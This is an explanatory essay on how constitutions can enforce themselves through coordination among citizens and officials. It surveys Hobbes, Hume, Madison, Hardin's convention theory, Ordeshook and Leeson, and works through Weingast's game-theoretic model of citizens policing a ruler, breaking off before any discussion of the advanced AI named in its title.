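# Self-enforcing constitutions: how coordination holds rulers to the law, and whether it could survive advanced AI

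## The problem of enforcing rules against the most powerful

A constitution is the set of basic rules, usually written, that establishes a government and limits what it may do. Most laws work because someone stronger than the lawbreaker is ready to punish him. The police can arrest a burglar, and a court can send bailiffs to a firm that breaks a contract. Constitutional limits apply to the people who command the police and the army, so it is not obvious who could punish a breach. Yet many rulers (the people or groups who control governments) keep to these limits even when breaking them would serve their interests. Some political theorists explain this by arguing that a constitution can be self-enforcing, meaning that everyone with the power to break its limits does better by keeping them, given what the others will do.

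Thomas Hobbes thought it impossible to bind a ruler by law. In *Of Civill Lawes*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that the sovereign, whether one man or an assembly, is not subject to the law because he can repeal any law that troubles him. Someone who can free himself whenever he likes is already free, so "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound." Adding a supervisor does not help, because the supervisor then becomes the real sovereign and is equally unbound. Hobbes remarked that if anybody else has the right to dissolve Parliament, they also have the right to control it, and Parliament is not sovereign.

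The legal scholar Daryl Levinson argues in *Parchment and Politics* (2011) that relying on courts to enforce a constitution, the usual modern answer, leaves open why anyone obeys the courts. A court has no soldiers, and the people whose obedience matters most are often the ones it has ruled against. Levinson borrows from Matthew Stephenson the puzzle of why "people with money and guns ever submit to people armed only with gavels." They have not always submitted. When Thomas Jefferson's Republicans took over the United States government in 1801, the defeated Federalists hoped to hold on to the judiciary. The new Congress repealed the Judiciary Act of 1801, began impeaching Federalist judges and, in Levinson's account, frightened the Supreme Court into docility.

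Levinson illustrates the difficulty with Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens' song but did not trust himself to resist it, so he had himself tied to a mast. A political community may likewise resolve in calm times to respect civil liberties in wartime. It is much harder to say what could bind the people in power once war has come and they have every means of freeing themselves.

James Madison, a principal designer of the United States Constitution, had seen written limits fail. In *The Federalist 48* (1788), a newspaper essay supporting ratification, he argued that it was not enough to mark the boundaries of each branch of government precisely and then trust to "these parchment barriers against the encroaching spirit of power." He pointed to Pennsylvania, where a council of censors was responsible for checking whether the branches had obeyed the state constitution. When the council met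 in 1783 and 1784, it found that the legislature had passed many laws without first printing the bills for the public to read, had violated trial by jury, and had changed judges' salaries that the constitution required to be fixed. Madison attributed some of these violations to the war, but not most of them. In a letter to Jefferson of 17 October 1788, he wrote that he had seen Virginia's bill of rights violated every time it conflicted with popular opinion.

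Madison proposed arranging the offices of government so that ambitious people in one branch would have reasons to resist ambitious people in another. As Levinson points out, this works only if officeholders' interests align with the constitutional rules and the arrangement of offices stays in place. Madison didn't explain what would ensure either condition. A majority strong enough to violate a bill of rights is presumably also strong enough to rewrite the rules for choosing senators.

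Later social science has often left the same gap. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) surveyed several fields and found that most accounts of law assume either a government that can already impose penalties or people with a natural taste for fairness and obedience. The first assumption doesn't help when it is the government that needs restraining, and the second doesn't explain where the taste comes from.

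In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), David Hume found nothing more surprising than how easily the few govern the many, since the governed always have force on their side. He concluded that government rests on opinion, because people obey when they think the government is useful or has a right to rule. Hume thought this held even under the harshest regimes. A Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead his praetorian guards "like men, by their opinion." Fear could not be the foundation of a tyrant's power, Hume argued, because his own physical strength reaches only a little way. The rest of his power depends on our opinion or on "the presumed opinion of others."

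A guardsman who despises the emperor may still obey because he expects the other guards to obey, and to kill him if he does not. If all the guards despise the emperor but each expects this of the rest, the emperor is safe. *The Federalist 49*, which most scholars attribute to Madison, states the general principle that the strength of a person's opinion, and its effect on what he does, depend much on how many others he thinks share it. This can embolden a crowd, but it also helps keep existing institutions in place. The paper was arguing against asking the people to settle every constitutional dispute, because frequent appeals would erode the respect that a government gains with age.

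In the letter to Jefferson, Madison wrote that under a monarchy the latent force of the nation is greater than the king's, and a charter of rights can serve as a standard for judging public acts and as "a signal for rousing & uniting the superior force of the community." He expected less of a charter in a republic, where the danger comes mainly from the majority and no greater force remains to rouse against it. He allowed that a bill of rights would still be useful if officials turned on the public. His reservation is serious, because a signal to unite does little for a minority whose fellow citizens profit from its mistreatment.

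### Coordination problems and prisoner's dilemmas

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, makes these remarks more precise. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis collected everyday examples of coordination problems, situations in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose, so they need a way to settle on the same solution. In driving, for example, it matters little whether people keep left or right, as long as they all do the same. In the smallest version, which *Convention for One Thought* (2026) uses to introduce Lewis's theory, two drivers get 1 each if their choices match and 0 if they do not. The first number in each cell is your payoff and the second is the other driver's.

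| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **You keep left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **You keep right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both matching cells are equilibria. In an equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. Lewis describes it as a situation where no one regrets his choice after learning how the others chose. The choices can differ from person to person. When a telephone call drops, it is an equilibrium for the original caller to ring back while the other person waits, and the reverse is also an equilibrium.

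An equilibrium also need not be good. Lewis borrows Rousseau's example of hunters who can catch a stag together or rabbits separately. If even one hunter leaves to chase a rabbit, the stag escapes. Everyone hunting the stag is an equilibrium. So is everyone catching rabbits and eating badly, because a hunter who waits alone for a stag eats nothing.

A prisoner's dilemma is a different kind of trouble. In the version that Kuhn (2025) tells in *Prisoner's Dilemma*, an encyclopedia entry, Tanya and Cinque are under arrest for a bank robbery and sit in separate cells. A prosecutor tells each of them that if one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses will go free and the other will serve a long sentence. Suppose also that they both get short sentences if both stay silent, and middling ones if both confess. With higher numbers for better outcomes, and Tanya's first, the payoffs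 might look like this:

| | Cinque stays silent | Cinque confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Tanya stays silent** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Tanya confesses** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Tanya does better by confessing whatever Cinque does, because she gets 3 instead of 2 if he stays silent and 1 instead of 0 if he confesses. The same holds for him, so both confess and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. Knowing what the other will do solves the problem for drivers choosing a side of the road, but not for Tanya and Cinque, because each would confess even if certain that the other would stay silent.

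Whether a clear constitution helps citizens resist a ruler who breaks the rules therefore depends on which game they are in. If each citizen would rather stay at home whatever the others do, resistance is a prisoner's dilemma, and even a perfectly clear constitution will not get anyone to join. Resistance is more like a stag hunt if each would join once enough others did, and in that case clarity could determine whether people resist.

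People can sometimes settle on one equilibrium out of many without communicating. In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they could not agree on a place beforehand. Many chose the clock at the information desk in Grand Central Station. Schelling called this kind of answer a focal point, a solution that people expect each other to pick because it stands out. He later told the Richmond Fed that many of his respondents were Yale students. Most New England colleges then took only men or only women, so couples met in New York, and all the trains went to Grand Central. Later students almost never gave that answer when he asked them. Focal points depend on shared experience and can fade with it, and the same may be true of clauses in very old constitutions.

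Standing out is not enough if people are unsure what others have noticed. Common knowledge is something everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. Suppose a landlord sends each of ten tenants a private letter announcing an unlawful rent rise. All ten may know that the rise is unlawful, but none knows whether the others do, and a tenant who refuses alone risks eviction. A notice in the hallway explaining the law, where the tenants see one another reading it, lets each of them count on the rest, even if they all already knew the rise was unlawful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* traces the idea back to Hume, who held that people can coordinate only if they know what behaviour to expect from one another, and credits Lewis with the first explicit analysis.

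Time can also change what people are willing to do. In a repeated game, the same people play the same game repeatedly. For example, two neighbours might share a drive that needs clearing after every snowfall, with the same payoffs as Tanya and Cinque. Each gets 2 if both shovel and 1 if neither does. If only one shovels, that neighbour gets 0 and the other gets 3. If it snowed only once, neither would shovel. Over many winters, each can follow a trigger strategy, which means cooperating until someone fails to and then never cooperating again.

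Whether that works depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next period counts relative to the present one. Shovelling every time is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² and so on, which sums to 2/(1 − δ). Shirking is worth 3 today and 1 in every later period, which sums to 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Shovelling is at least as good when δ is ½ or more, so neighbours keep the drive clear only if they are patient enough. Levinson applies the same logic to elections. A losing party may hand over power because it expects to win again and because both sides want to avoid fighting over control of the government.

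### The coordination answer

The coordination answer to Hobbes starts from Hume's observation that a ruler has little force of his own. He depends on soldiers and officials to carry out his orders and on everybody else to put up with them. When he commits a transgression, an act that breaks the accepted limits on his power, those who see it can challenge him, at some harm to themselves, or acquiesce. A lone challenger suffers that harm and achieves nothing, but enough people acting together can make the ruler back down or remove him. Each person therefore wants to know what the rest will do, and a limit in a well-known constitution can serve as the focal point. When the ruler crosses it, each person expects the others to act and so has a reason to act too. A ruler who foresees this does better by staying within the limit. Nobody has to stand above him to enforce it, so Hobbes's regress never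 starts. In Homer, the ropes likewise held Ulysses because his crew had tied them and would not undo them when he begged. The best-known versions of this answer are Russell Hardin's argument that a constitution is a convention and not a contract, and Barry Weingast's model of citizens policing a ruler.

The same reasoning also explains tyranny. If everyone expects everyone else to acquiesce, then acquiescing is each person's best choice, and a ruler can violate a constitution that all his subjects value.

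This makes the theory hard to test, because an account that fits both restrained and unrestrained rulers can explain any outcome after the fact. Where limits do hold, there is often nothing to observe. A ruler may leave newspapers open because he fears an uprising or because he has no wish to close them.

Researchers can still test the role of expectations. If the coordination answer is right, people should be more willing to challenge a ruler when they expect more people to join them. Replacing a vague rule with a clear one, or private messages with a public announcement, changes those expectations without changing anyone's grievances or weapons, and it should change how often people resist and how far rulers dare to go. A sudden, flagrant breach should also meet more resistance than a series of small, ambiguous ones, the "gradual & well-timed advances" that Madison mentioned to Jefferson.

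The theory would be weakened if people stayed at home even when they felt sure that others would turn out. That would suggest a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person prefers to leave the risk to somebody else. The theory would also be weakened if people recognised a breach, knew that others recognised it too, and accepted it because their own side gained, as Madison expected of majorities.

The hardest cases to interpret are those in which rulers respect limits even though their subjects have no obvious way to act together, because other mechanisms could be restraining the rulers. Besides repeated dealings between parties, Levinson points to the effort politicians and advocacy groups have put into learning to work the existing system, which gives them a stake in keeping it. A constitution could enforce itself in these ways without a public ready to resist. Countries with old and stable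 institutions tend to have all of these conditions at once, so the survival of their constitutions is weak evidence for any one explanation.

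## Hardin's argument that a constitution is a convention and not a contract

The American political theorist Russell Hardin set out his version of the coordination answer in a 1989 essay, "Why a Constitution?", and defended it for the next twenty-five years. He thought the social contract tradition was wrong about how constitutions work. That tradition holds that a government has authority because the people under it agreed, or would agree, to obey it.

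In *Social Yes; Contract No* (2014), Hardin points out that a third party, usually the state, enforces ordinary contracts, but no outside party enforces a constitution. Looking for an outside enforcer leads back to Hobbes's regress. Klochko and Ordeshook point out in *Toward a General Theory of Constitutional Design* that the argument is circular if the court enforces the limits on the legislature and the legislature enforces the limits on the court.

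Hardin raised other objections in *Contractarianism* (1990). A real contract is evidence of what the parties want. If you sell your house for a certain price, others can infer that you preferred the money to the house. A hypothetical social contract provides no such evidence, because a philosopher must already know people's interests to work out what they would sign. Hardin also denied that agreement is enough to make an arrangement right, and he thought an imagined agreement would give no one a motive to keep it. He told Buarque and Lattman-Weltman (2013), in *Interview with Russell Hardin*, that "conventionalism" would be a more accurate name for what social contract theorists were trying to describe. He also recalled that a lawyer reviewing one of his books spent half the review explaining this argument and the other half insisting that a constitution is a contract.

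### From repeated dealings to a convention

People who deal with each other repeatedly can cooperate without an enforcer. The two neighbours with the shared drive kept shovelling because each expected the other to stop if he did. Hardin thought this explanation incomplete, because there are usually many ways to cooperate and people have to follow the same one. Calvert and Johnson (1998), in *Interpretation and Coordination in Constitutional Politics*, illustrate his point with two players whose patterns of cooperation don't match. Suppose one neighbour thinks they agreed to clear the drive after odd-numbered snowfalls, and the other thinks they agreed on even-numbered ones. Each shovels on the first day he thinks counts, and on each later one he copies what the other did the last time. The first neighbour shovels alone after the first snowfall, and the second shovels alone after the next.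 Each has now seen the other break the agreement as he understood it, so neither ever shovels again. Both would have been better off following the same pattern, whichever one it was.

Framers of a constitution face a harder version of this problem, because they usually disagree about which rules are best. At the Philadelphia convention of 1787, which drafted the United States Constitution, delegates from large states wanted seats in Congress allotted by population, and delegates from small states wanted equal votes. With made-up payoffs, and the large states' number first, their position was something like this:

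| | Small states back seats by population | Small states back equal votes |
|---|---|---|
| **Large states back seats by population** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Large states back equal votes** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both matching cells are equilibria, as they were for the drivers, but now each side has a favourite. Suppose the two sides cannot talk, and each backs its favourite two times out of three. This too is an equilibrium, because neither side can raise its average by changing its own odds. But they end up on different plans five times in nine, and each side averages only 2/3. Both sides would do better by settling on either plan, since each would get at least 1 even under the other's favourite.

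Real delegates can talk to each other, and these delegates agreed on a Congress with one chamber of each kind. In Calvert and Johnson's account of Hardin, a bargain like this becomes a focal point for everybody else. Once enough people accept it, the rest do better by going along, including those who had no part in the bargaining and would have preferred something different. A convention, unlike a contract, can therefore bind people who never agreed to it.

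Hardin gives two reasons why the convention lasts once established. First, anyone who departs from it alone ends up worse off, often without anyone having to punish them. A state that kept sending delegates to the old Congress after 1789 would have found no delegates from other states there. Second, replacing the convention requires a great many people to move to new rules together, which is difficult even when most of them would prefer the new rules. In the 1989 essay, as quoted by Klochko and Ordeshook, Hardin calls the establishment of a constitution "a massive act of coordination" that afterwards generates its own incentives and expectations.

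In the 1990s, László Sólyom, the president of Hungary's Constitutional Court, said he saw little point in replacing a constitution that was supposed to be provisional, since it worked and people had come to accept it. Calvert and Johnson also cite people in Poland who suggested just taking any old Western European constitution. Both attitudes make sense if what matters most is that everybody follows the same rules, but they make less sense to people who expect to lose under those rules for a generation.

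Hardin drew much of his theory from Hume, a starting point that the political philosopher Brian Barry disputed. *David Hume as a Social Theorist* (Barry 2010) argues that Hume's conventions of justice solve a prisoner's dilemma, which only a state can solve in any but a small society. If each person gains by cheating while everyone else obeys, shared expectations will not keep order, and Hardin needs the enforcer he has just dismissed. Part of the answer is that Hardin's theory is far more convincing about why tax inspectors obey a particular government than about why taxpayers pay. Tax evasion is a prisoner's dilemma, and the state deals with it by fining evaders. Which government the inspectors obey is much closer to a coordination problem, because an inspector who reports to a government that nobody else recognises achieves nothing.

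### Acquiescence and mutual advantage

Social contract theorists say that citizens consent to their government. Hardin preferred Hume's term, acquiescence. He told Buarque and Lattman-Weltman that consent is active, as when you sign your name to agree to the sale of a house. But the party that wins an election will govern whether you consent or not, and you only need to put up with it. He pointed to the 40 per cent or so of Americans who would not vote in that year's presidential election and would live with the result. He also cited James Madison and the pseudonymous "Brutus", who were on opposite sides of the ratification debate but both thought that a constitution could work only if people acquiesced in it.

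Acquiescence can mean letting a ruler's breach of the rules pass, but Hardin mostly uses it to mean going along with the rules themselves, as when a losing candidate's supporters go back to work the next morning. He thought most people do this because fighting the constitution would leave them worse off than living under it, and he did not think this obliged them to obey it. He admitted that acquiescence is very difficult to measure. People who are content, indifferent or afraid can all behave the same way, so the fact that they put up with a constitution is poor evidence of why they do.

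If most people need only acquiesce, a constitution needs positive support from far fewer. In *Liberalism, Constitutionalism, and Democracy* (1999), Hardin argues that stable constitutional government is possible only where a society's important power groups can be coordinated for their mutual advantage. These groups could wreck the arrangement if they turned against it, so each must do better under the constitution than in the disorder that would follow its collapse. They need not share values, and the constitution need not be any group's first choice. Everyone else need not actively support it, as long as they have no better option than going along.

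The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg has tried to defend the contract view against this argument by limiting who is party to the contract. As Galligan and Versteeg (2013) describe his position in *Social and Political Foundations of Constitutions*, a constitution is a contract among the elites who negotiate it, and the rest of the population merely acquiesces. This is a good description of how people often write constitutions, with lawyers haggling over terms and copying standard clauses from earlier documents. It also explains why a constitution has the particular contents it has, which Hardin's theory leaves open. But the elites still have no court above them once they have signed, so something like Hardin's convention has to keep them to the bargain.

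### The American founding

Hardin's main example is the United States. The Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, required every state legislature to approve any change. The framers ignored this rule and provided that their new Constitution would take effect among the states that ratified it once nine of the thirteen had done so. This is awkward for a contract theory because it broke the terms of the existing agreement, but Hardin sees it as the way conventions begin. By the summer of 1788, enough states had joined that the others faced a new choice. As Hardin told Buarque and Lattman-Weltman, they could accept the Constitution or break up the nation. A delegate who thought the document badly flawed might still vote for it to avoid a breakup.

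The last states to join show how much pressure a state can face in such a choice. North Carolina and Rhode Island were still outside the union when George Washington took office in 1789. Rhode Island ratified in May 1790, by 34 votes to 32, after the Senate had passed a bill to cut off trade with it. Staying out had disadvantages of its own, and the states already inside were ready to add to them.

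Hardin reads the Constitution as mainly about commerce. Under the Articles, states could tax one another's goods and Congress had no power to stop them. Merchants and planters who sold across state lines or overseas stood to gain from a single national market, and they were among the groups whose refusal could have made the new government fail. The same reasoning applied to religion, where the parties disagreed much more deeply. The country had so many denominations that none could expect to control the government. Even people who wanted an official religion could see that it might be someone else's, so they acquiesced in having none. In his 2012 interview, when Egypt was struggling over a new constitution, Hardin doubted that it could do the same, because one religious group there was large enough to hope to win.

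The bargain left out many people. Nearly 700,000 of the 3.9 million people counted in the 1790 census were enslaved. The Constitution barred Congress from ending the import of slaves before 1808 and required free states to return those who escaped. Women had almost no political rights, many poorer men could not vote, and Native American nations took no part in founding a state that would later take their land. Hardin's theory accounts for this pattern well. Southern planters could have kept their states out of the union, so the framers made concessions to them. Enslaved people had no comparable way to block the new government, and it offered them nothing. Hardin uses "mutual advantage" to mean advantage to those whose cooperation the new government needed, not to everyone.

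### Ordeshook on what makes a constitution stable

In *Constitutional Stability* (1992), the political scientist Peter Ordeshook applied Hardin's idea to the design of institutions. He agreed that a constitution coordinates people and is not a contract, but he paid more attention to the other ways people can coordinate. As Calvert and Johnson report his argument, these include language, race and ethnicity, and a constitution has to create expectations strong enough to override them. A voter who expects every other voter to back the candidate of their own ethnic group has good reason to do the same, whatever the constitution provides.

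Ordeshook separated the choice of procedures from the choice of policies made under them. Even when a legislator sees that scrapping a rule would win today's vote, he does better to keep the rule and fight about the policy. He cannot know which rule will favour him in ten years, and scrapping this one invites everyone else to reopen the rest. Politicians therefore have a reason for restraint even if they dislike the constitution. This reason is weaker for a party that expects to stay in power indefinitely, because such a party knows quite well which procedures will benefit it.

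Galligan and Versteeg observe that Hardin gives the written text a fairly small role and emphasizes the working system of government. Ordeshook gives the wording a much larger role. He and Klochko argue that it would matter little if the House of Representatives had 345 members instead of 435, or if each state had three senators instead of two, so long as nobody could dispute the number whenever it suited them. They therefore recommend short provisions, because complicated rules cannot coordinate people. Everyone understands that the young should give up a bus seat to an old woman, but nobody would follow a version of the rule that specified ages, distances and the weight of her shopping. Klochko and Ordeshook also recommend drafting a constitution in private and ratifying it in public, with as many people as possible involved in ratification, so that each citizen can see the others accepting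 it.

Chen and Ordeshook (1994), in *Constitutional Secession Clauses*, make the case that wording matters more exactly. They model a federation as a game among three members, one of which is at a disadvantage and might leave. Under certain conditions the game has two equilibria. In one, the disadvantaged member secedes and the others let it go. In the other, it stays because the others would punish it for leaving. The members' interests are the same in both, so interests alone cannot determine which one occurs. A secession clause can, by setting each member's expectations of the others. This is the clearest demonstration in the literature that words could matter to people who care only about their own interests. The result is about a model, though, and Klochko and Ordeshook concede that they cannot test their suggestion that the American Constitution's silence on secession helped to bring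 on the Civil War. Ordeshook had earlier called that war a success for the Constitution, which suggests that judging a constitution's success depends heavily on what one counts as stability.

### Injustice, passivity and the example of clubs

If all a constitution has to do is coordinate people, it can coordinate them on something terrible. Critics have complained that by this standard the Soviet Union, Afghanistan under the Taliban and Belarus all had successful constitutions. Galligan and Versteeg accept this but deny that it harms the theory. They argue that a government that functions and that people put up with has passed a minimum test, and that whether it is a good government is a separate question. Hardin could say the same, since he had denied that agreement makes an arrangement right and had no reason to think that coordination does.

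That answer is sound as far as it goes, but the difficulty of moving everyone to new rules protects a bad constitution just as well as a good one. The groups that an arrangement treats most harshly will often be the least able to threaten it, so on Hardin's account some of the worst injustices should be among the most durable. This prediction is bleak but not obviously wrong. A constitution's long life therefore does not prove that it serves the people living under it.

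Some readers have also taken Hardin to be advising people to leave politics alone, and he gave them grounds. In an interview with Buarque and Lattman-Weltman, he described acquiescence as citizens electing a government and then getting out of its way. He disapproved of campaigns to persuade the uninformed to vote, and he thought democracy good at settling marginal questions and poor at settling fundamental ones. Yet he did not accept institutions just because they existed. In the same interview he called the electoral college, through which Americans choose their president, "a really dumb thing," and attacked state laws that made it harder for black people, students and the elderly to vote.

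Hardin's theory leaves more room for reform than his tone suggests. If people keep to a rule because they expect others to, then reformers who can change those expectations can change the rule. This is easier with a demand that everyone can recognise, such as the right to vote, than with a general call for a fairer society. Reformers can also use the procedures the constitution already provides, so they do not have to coordinate everyone from scratch. People can withdraw their cooperation from one institution, such as a police force they distrust, and hamper it without trying to overthrow the state. The charge of passivity therefore fails against the theory as a whole. It has more force against Hardin's picture of the good citizen, because he says little about when citizens should obstruct the government rather than stay out of its way.

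The economist Peter Leeson raises a different doubt about whether a government's constitution can enforce itself at all. In *Government, clubs, and constitutions*, Leeson (2011) compares governments with private clubs that sell their members protection and other services. His historical examples are the land clubs, mining clubs and wagon trains of the nineteenth-century American West, where settlers arrived before the federal government did. A club's owner loses money if he breaks the rules and members leave, and they have other clubs to go to. Members also choose to join people with similar aims, so they tend to agree on what counts as a violation and can punish it together, for instance by all leaving at once.

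Leeson argues that a government has none of these features strongly. It has no competitor on its own territory, and it rules over people who want different things. Its revenue comes from taxing what they produce, which gives it reasons to break its promises. Suppose citizens adopt a constitution that leaves them poorer but with more free time. A government that wants revenue will be tempted to override it, because it cannot tax their leisure. Leeson accepts that federalism, elections and a short list of permitted powers make a government somewhat more like a club. But these are provisions of the constitution, and he sees nothing to make a government obey them when it does not want to.

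Hardin's theory has an answer to that last step. A real government consists of thousands of people, each of whom has to guess whose orders the others will follow, but Leeson treats it as a single party deciding whether to keep its word. A clause ending a president's term on a certain day can change those people's guesses even with nobody above the president to enforce it, much as a secession clause does in Chen and Ordeshook's model. Leeson comes close to granting this in a footnote, where he says that states may resist a central government that tries to take back powers from them. His point about like-minded members punishing a club's owner together is also a coordination argument, and it applies outside clubs as well. The clubs also have their own weakness. Robert Nozick, whom Leeson discusses, argued that competing private protectors would eventually become a state.

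Leeson is still right about the comparison, because leaving a country is far harder than leaving a wagon train, and citizens disagree more about what their rules mean than members of a wagon train do. A government can therefore break more of its promises before anyone makes it stop, and Hardin does not estimate how many.

### When the ruler breaks the convention

Hardin explains well why nobody sets up a rival Congress, but he says much less about a ruler who takes over the existing one and breaks the rules from inside. Rule breakers suffer automatically because they are acting differently from everyone else, but people are used to following a ruler. If he cancels an election and the officials turn up for work as usual, the clerk who stays at home is the one acting differently. Because it is hard to get everyone to change course at once, people then acquiesce in the violation just as they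 had acquiesced in the constitution.

People who might resist a ruler also have to agree that he has broken the rules. Calvert and Johnson criticise both Hardin and Ordeshook for treating coordination as something the framers achieve once, after which applying the rules is more or less automatic. But courts and politicians argue constantly about what the rules require, and each dispute is a new coordination problem that the original text did not solve.

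Hardin's theory does not explain why one Hungarian government held back from using its supermajority to control the constitution and a later one did not. In 1994 the Socialists won a majority of seats with 33 per cent of the vote, and their coalition held a supermajority in parliament. Even so, the parliamentary committee preparing a new constitution adopted voting rules that gave parties outside the government a say. Calvert and Johnson think the winners were afraid of discrediting the young constitutional order. By 2012 Viktor Orbán's government, which also had more than two-thirds of the seats, had rewritten the constitution to suit itself. Hardin told Buarque and Lattman-Weltman that this was one of the two saddest cases in modern constitutionalism. Both governments had the votes, and both had been through the same transition from communism. To explain why they acted differently, the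 theory would have to identify who could have acted together against a government that went too far, and how each of them would have known that the others were ready.

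## Weingast's model of citizens policing a ruler

Barry Weingast, a political scientist at Stanford University, built a model around two questions that Hardin left open: who could act together against a ruler who breaks the rules, and what would make each of them willing to do it. He started from a problem in economics. A market economy needs a government strong enough to protect property, but such a government can also seize it. In *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, Weingast (1995) argued that England and the United States grew rich partly because federalism limited the state's ability to confiscate wealth. But federalism is also a set of rules that a national government could break, so he needed to explain why the government obeyed them. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) extended his explanation to citizens' rights in general,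 arguing that democracy is stable only where officials have an interest in respecting the limits on their own power. Citizens can give officials that interest by acting together, but they must first solve a coordination problem.

The model is a game between a ruler and two groups of citizens, A and B. The ruler moves first. He can respect the limits on his power, wrong both groups, or divide and conquer by wronging one group (the victim) and sharing the gains with the other (the beneficiary) so that it does not resist. Each group sees what he has done and then challenges him or acquiesces, without knowing what the other group has decided. A transgression fails only if both groups challenge it.

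The economists Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui assigned payoffs to the game so that they could run it in a laboratory. In the version in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (2012), a ruler who respects the limits gets 6 and each group gets 8. Suppose that group A are farmers and group B are merchants. A group that is wronged loses 6, but the ruler gains only 3, because half of what he takes goes to waste, as when confiscated grain rots in a warehouse. If he wrongs the farmers alone, he passes 1 of his 3 to the merchants. A group that challenges him loses 1 whether or not the challenge works. If both groups challenge him, each keeps its 8, minus the 1 for challenging, and the ruler gets nothing. Each cell gives the payoffs in the order ruler, farmers, merchants.

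| The ruler | Both acquiesce | Only the farmers challenge | Only the merchants challenge | Both challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Respects the limits** | 6, 8, 8 | – | – | – |
| **Wrongs both groups** | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |
| **Wrongs the farmers, pays the merchants** | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |
| **Wrongs the merchants, pays the farmers** | 8, 9, 2 | 8, 8, 2 | 8, 9, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |

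The three players together get 22 when the ruler respects the limits, 19 when he wrongs one group and 16 when he wrongs both. Successful resistance leaves them with 14. The citizens therefore want the ruler to see that they are ready to resist, so that he respects the limits and they don't have to.

### A single meeting

Suppose first that the three meet only once. If the ruler wrongs both groups, the farmers and merchants are in a stag hunt. Each gets 7 if both challenge and 2 if both acquiesce, and a group that challenges alone gets 1. If the farmers think that the merchants will challenge with probability *p*, they can expect 7*p* + 1(1 − *p*) from challenging and 2 from acquiescing. They should challenge if *p* is at least 1/6. With these payoffs, a group can have good reason to resist even if it thinks the other probably won't, but it will acquiesce if it is sure the other will.

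The incentives change when the ruler wrongs only the farmers. If the farmers acquiesce, the merchants get 9 by acquiescing too and 8 by challenging. If the farmers challenge, the merchants get 9 by acquiescing and 7 by joining the challenge. The merchants therefore do better by taking the bribe, whatever the farmers do. The farmers can work this out, and challenging alone would leave them with 1 instead of 2, so they acquiesce as well.

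This is worse for the farmers than a prisoner's dilemma would be. Tanya and Cinque would both gain if they could bind themselves to stay silent, but the merchants would gain nothing by binding themselves to resist, because they get 7 when resistance succeeds and 9 when the ruler's transgression does. Madison doubted that a bill of rights could rouse a majority against wrongs it wanted done, and the merchants are in much the same position as that majority.

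Cason and Mui point out that talking should not help if everyone cares only about their own payoff. The merchants can promise to join a challenge, but the farmers know that the merchants would do better by breaking the promise. Talking can help more when the ruler wrongs both groups, because a group that expects the other to keep its promise will want to keep its own.

The single meeting has three equilibria in pure strategies, where nobody chooses at random. In one, the ruler wrongs both groups, and each acquiesces because it expects the other to. In the other two, he wrongs either the farmers or the merchants and pays the other group. These divide-and-conquer equilibria require both groups to be ready to challenge a ruler who wrongs both, since he would otherwise do so and get 12 instead of 8. The groups' ability to coordinate therefore protects them from the worst outcome but can't prevent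 all transgression, because a ruler who respects the limits gets 6 and can always get 8 by dividing them.

### When a beneficiary will resist

Merchants who take the ruler's bribe today may need the farmers' help tomorrow. Weingast modeled this by repeating the game indefinitely and giving the players trigger strategies. Each group challenges every transgression, whoever the victim is, as long as the other group has always done the same. The ruler respects the limits as long as neither group has let a transgression pass. If either group ever does, both groups acquiesce to all later transgressions, and the ruler transgresses against both in every period.

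Suppose that the ruler wrongs the farmers and the farmers challenge him. If the merchants join in, they get 7 now and 8 in every later period. If they take the bribe, they get 9 now and 2 in every later period. With a discount factor of δ, joining in is worth 7 + 8δ/(1 − δ), and taking the bribe is worth 9 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Joining in costs the merchants 2 today and saves them 6 in each later period, so they will do it if

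6δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, which means δ ≥ 1/4.

Cason and Mui give the same threshold. For other payoffs, let *L* be the loss from being wronged, *b* the bribe and *c* the cost of challenging. A beneficiary who resists gives up *b* + *c* today to save *L* in every later period, and will do so if

δ ≥ (*b* + *c*)/(*L* + *b* + *c*).

In this game that is 2/8. The calculation does not include the farmers' suffering. *L* is what the merchants themselves stand to lose later, so they would make the same choice even if they despised the farmers.

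The other players have no reason to depart from the plan. The farmers, as victims, get 7 by challenging and would get 2 by acquiescing, now and later. The ruler gets 6 by respecting the limits and nothing by crossing them. The ruler himself carries out the punishment for failing to resist him, which is odd but essential to the model. This punishment doesn't require anybody to act against their own interest. Once cooperation has broken down, the ruler gets 12, his best possible payoff, and neither group can improve on 2 by challenging alone.

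A ruler can raise the threshold by offering a larger bribe or by making resistance more dangerous. If he gave the merchants everything he took from the farmers, the bribe would be 3 and δ would have to be at least 0.4. If he kept the bribe at 1 but had troops fire on crowds, so that the cost of challenging rose from 1 to 5, δ would have to be at least ½. Both thresholds are low, since people who discount the future by 5 per cent a year have a δ of about 0.6 even if each period lasts ten years. Impatience is therefore probably seldom the main reason for taking the bribe, although the exact numbers don't matter much because Cason and Mui chose the payoffs for a laboratory. It could be the main reason when a group's leaders have shorter horizons than its members. For example, the head of a merchants' guild who plans to retire next year may accept a small bribe that leaves the guild worse off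 in later years.

Whether the merchants resist depends more on whether they expect to be the next victims than on how patient they are. The calculation assumes that merchants who take the bribe will become victims in the next period, but they may not believe this. Cason and Mui note that if the players care only about their own payoffs, there is also an equilibrium in which the ruler wrongs the same group forever. He takes from the farmers in every period, and both groups acquiesce unless he takes from both at once. The merchants then get 9 in every period, more than the 8 they would get from a ruler who kept to the law.

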